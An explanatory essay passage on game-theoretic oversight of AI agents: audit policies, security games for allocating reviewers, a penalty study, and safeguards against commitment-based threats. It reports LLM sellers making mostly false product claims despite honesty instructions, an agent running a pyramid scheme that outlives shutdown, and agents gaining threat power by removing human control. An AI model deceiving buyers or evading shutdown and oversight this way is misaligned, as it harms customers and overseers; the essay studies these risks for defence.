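In their example, half the applicants belong to a low category and half to a high one. An applicant receives 1 for a low claim and 2 for a high one. An audit costs the agency 1, and an applicant caught making a false high claim pays a penalty of 4. An honest claim is worth 3 to the agency from a low applicant and 4 from a high one, and a false claim is worth nothing.

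If the agency audits high claims with probability *p*, a low applicant gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying. A low applicant therefore does better by lying if *p* is below one quarter. If *p* is just above one quarter, everybody is honest and the agency gets about 1.88 per applicant. If *p* is exactly one quarter, low applicants are indifferent and might all lie, which would leave the agency with 0.25. Das and colleagues assume that agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor, so they recommend staying slightly above such thresholds. Their algorithm finds a policy as close to the best as the auditor wants, in time that grows with the square of the number of categories.

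A higher penalty provably never hurts the auditor. If the penalty doubles to 8, the agency can deter lying by auditing one high claim in eight, which saves money.

A fixed budget makes the problem harder. Suppose the agency can run only 20 audits for 100 applicants. If everyone is honest, 50 people make high claims and each faces a 40% chance of an audit, so applicants do better by being honest. If everyone makes a high claim, the chance falls to 20%, so lying becomes the better choice. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agency needs more than 25 audits to rule out the second.

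Only the auditor can commit in this model. Das and colleagues contrast it with work by Jalota and colleagues in which agents can commit to a misreporting strategy. In the example with a penalty of 4 and no fixed budget, suppose the low applicants could commit as a group before the agency chose its policy. They could promise that just over half of them would be honest if the agency never audited, and that all of them would lie otherwise. If the agency did audit, its best policy would be to audit every high claim, which would bring in 1 per applicant. Never auditing would bring in slightly more, so the agency would choose that, and the low applicants would average almost 1.5 instead of 1.

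A higher penalty weakens this threat too. If the penalty were 11, the agency could guarantee itself 1.8 by auditing 40% of high claims, and the low applicants could raise their average only to about 1.1. Thousands of separate applicants would struggle to make such a commitment. One operator with thousands of agents could make it more easily, so an auditor needs to know which agents have the same operator.

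### Where to look

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to decide how an overseer should divide limited reviewing effort. In these games, a defender commits to checking several targets at random. The attacker knows the probability of each target being checked, but not which target the defender will check that day, and chooses one to attack.

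Suppose one reviewer can check an AI model's answers in either medicine or coding. An undetected failure does 8 units of harm in medicine and 2 in coding. If the reviewer always checks medicine, an attacker can do 2 units of harm through coding. If the reviewer splits the time equally, the attacker targets medicine and does 4 units of harm on average. The best plan is to check medicine 80% of the time and coding 20%, which limits the attacker to 1.6 units of harm on average with either target.

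Security games have a good record outside AI. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used them to plan patrols, and Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. For AI, Kim and colleagues suggest using these games to check the human feedback used to train models, to assign reviewers before a model's release, and to decide which models should handle which tasks. They report no experiments on these uses, and acknowledge that an overseer would often struggle to estimate the harm from each kind of failure.

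The attacker in a security game can't commit, but commitment wouldn't help it in the example above. One side's loss is the other's gain, so the attacker can't win a concession by threatening an outcome that is worse for both. An attacker who committed first, even to a rule that responded to the published probabilities, would still average 1.6. Oversight of a legitimate company is different, because the company and its overseer usually both want the product to stay on the market. The threat to leave in the first example relied on that shared interest.

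### Penalties without knowing the truth

Audits and reviews depend on the overseer being able to find out the truth by looking. An online marketplace often can't, because only the seller knows whether a jacket is waterproof. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers based on language models in a simulated marketplace built from real product catalogues. When the sellers were under pressure to beat competitors, 63–80% of the claims they added were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest.

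Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only customer complaints, some of which are mistaken. In each round, a seller's reputation falls by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

before a small automatic recovery. Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* is its complaint rate. The platform ignores complaints up to the level *τ*, *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty, and *λ* makes it harsher for sellers with a good reputation. In the experiments, *τ* was about 0.075 and *λ* about 3.6. A seller with a 7% complaint rate therefore loses nothing. At any rate above 7.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The extra severity makes up for the fact that buyers trust highly rated sellers more and so complain less often about their false claims.

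Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89–96% under the five other penalties tested. The platform also protected buyers, because sellers with low reputations sold less.

However, the penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when their own software added a short note after each fall in reputation, telling them to reconsider their recent changes. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of false claims fell by about 0.6 for the two models that lied most, to 0.16 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.20 for Llama 3.3 70B. A leader's rule may therefore fail because the followers don't work out their best response to it. Newer models might work it out without a reminder. Until they do, a platform would need a way to add the note to software that independent sellers control.

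The sellers in this study respond to the penalty but can't commit to anything, and Yang and colleagues leave collusion between sellers to future work. The platform estimates *τ* from the sellers' complaint rates, and this estimate is reliable only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

### Should agents have commitment devices?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the power to make credible commitments as "dual-use". Without it, others may have little trust in agents that are easy to create, delete and disguise, and useful deals won't happen. Mistrust can also lead to conflict. Hammond and colleagues mention the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia contributed to the First World War, which might not have happened if Russia could have bound itself not to expand.

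Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could fund shared projects through assurance contracts, which, like Kickstarter, collect pledges only if enough people make them. They also suggest that future agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors do the same. That conditional commitment needs the same kind of commitment device as the Grim Forker.

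However, Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments make extortion easier. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware would be more effective if the criminals could bind themselves to restore the files after payment. The dangerous commitment here is a promise, so a rule that banned only threats would not prevent it.

Commitments can also lock in mistakes. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled its leaders, and a false alarm could have been very hard to correct. Leaving a person in charge doesn't always help. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

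Other harms fall on people who never agreed to anything. Chan and colleagues expect that better cooperation between agents could harm people who are less able to use the same technology. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that tries to increase its funds by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep attracting victims long after somebody shut down the agent.

The benefits and the worst harms mostly come from different kinds of commitment. For ordinary trade, an agent needs to lock up a limited sum of money for a short time or delete some data, while a catastrophic threat requires it to bind itself to a destructive action that nobody can stop. Restricting commitments by what they can do therefore seems more sensible than allowing or banning commitment devices altogether. Mutual restraint between AI companies is a harder case, because it would need strong and lasting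 commitments.

### Which measures remove the power to commit?

Most of the proposed safeguards aim to catch errors and fraud. They may or may not stop a company from using a commitment to pressure someone else.

| Measure | Can the agent or its owner still commit? |
|---|---|
| Human approval before signing | Yes, but more slowly |
| Human approval before the final action | No, if that person is free to refuse |
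| Cancellation period | Yes, once the period ends |
| Delay before a transaction takes effect | Yes |
| Reversal by a third party | Only to things the third party won't reverse |
| Spending cap | Yes, up to the cap |
| No access to smart contracts | Yes, through other devices |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that a human approve any irreversible or high-value transaction. This wouldn't help the regulator in the example with the strict and light rules. The company's managers would approve the contract to leave, because it raises their payoff from 1 to 3.

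The result changes if a person must approve the departure itself, after the regulator has chosen the strict rule. That person gets 1 by staying and 0 by leaving, so they stay. The regulator can foresee this, so the threat to leave is empty again. Hammond and colleagues favour such human control where the stakes are highest, and point to efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They also recognise that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives anyone who wants to make a strong threat a reason to remove human control.

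Reid and colleagues also propose cancellation periods for high-value deals. A cancellation period protects only those who can act before it ends. Suppose the company can cancel its contract to leave within 14 days. If the regulator adopts the strict rule on day 10, the company cancels and stays. But if it waits until day 20, the contract is binding and the threat works.

A different cancellation rule, which lets the two sides cancel a commitment at any time if both agree, might separate many threats from promises. Once the regulator has adopted the strict rule, both sides would rather cancel the contract than see the company leave. But a seller who is owed money would refuse to cancel, so the buyer's promise to pay would still be binding. The company could still pressure the regulator by asking for a concession in return for cancelling, but it could no longer claim that the contract left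 it no choice. Hammond and colleagues suggest related research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change.

Delays offer weaker protection against threats. Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory pause between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to stop many agents from driving prices up or down together. A pause could work well for that purpose, but when one agent threatens another, it mainly gives the target more time to read the threat.

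If a bank or platform reliably reversed payments made under threat, extortion for money would no longer be profitable, though no rollback can undo physical harm. Chan and colleagues discuss such rollbacks mainly as a remedy for agents that malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. They note that merchants dislike sales that might be reversed, and that users may supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to reverse. Charging users a premium or a deductible, as insurers do, could reduce this carelessness.

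Marino and Juels propose several limits on agents that use cryptocurrency, including spending caps, wallets that need a human's signature, and kill switches for smart contracts. Whether a kill switch undermines the company's threat depends on who holds the switch. If the company can switch off its own contract to back out, it has made no commitment. If only the regulator can switch it off, the regulator can cancel the threat. If the switch belongs to a neutral party that acts only in cases of fraud, the threat stands.

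A spending cap limits how much an agent can lock up, but if sellers can verify the cap, it also commits the agent to paying no more, like the travel agent's 2,000-euro limit in the second section.

Denying agents access to smart contracts would remove the cheapest commitment device but leave deposits, secure hardware and ordinary legal contracts available. Marino and Juels warn that agents may learn to use blockchain tools that nobody gave them. A company's managers could also sign the contract themselves, as Hajjar's liquidity providers could.

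Reputation could replace some of these devices. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a lasting identifier so that others can check how it has behaved. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend both reputation systems and smart contracts, which would let agents make enforceable promises. That combination makes sense if the contracts can hold only limited sums, but much less if they can control whether a company's agents stay in a market.

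These limits bind only those who obey them, so an operator who ignores them may get to lead in place of one who complies. But complying gives an operator some protection, because an agent that visibly can't make commitments, like the buyer in the escrow example, is a poor target for anyone trying to force it to make one. The agent can still give in to a demand for money.
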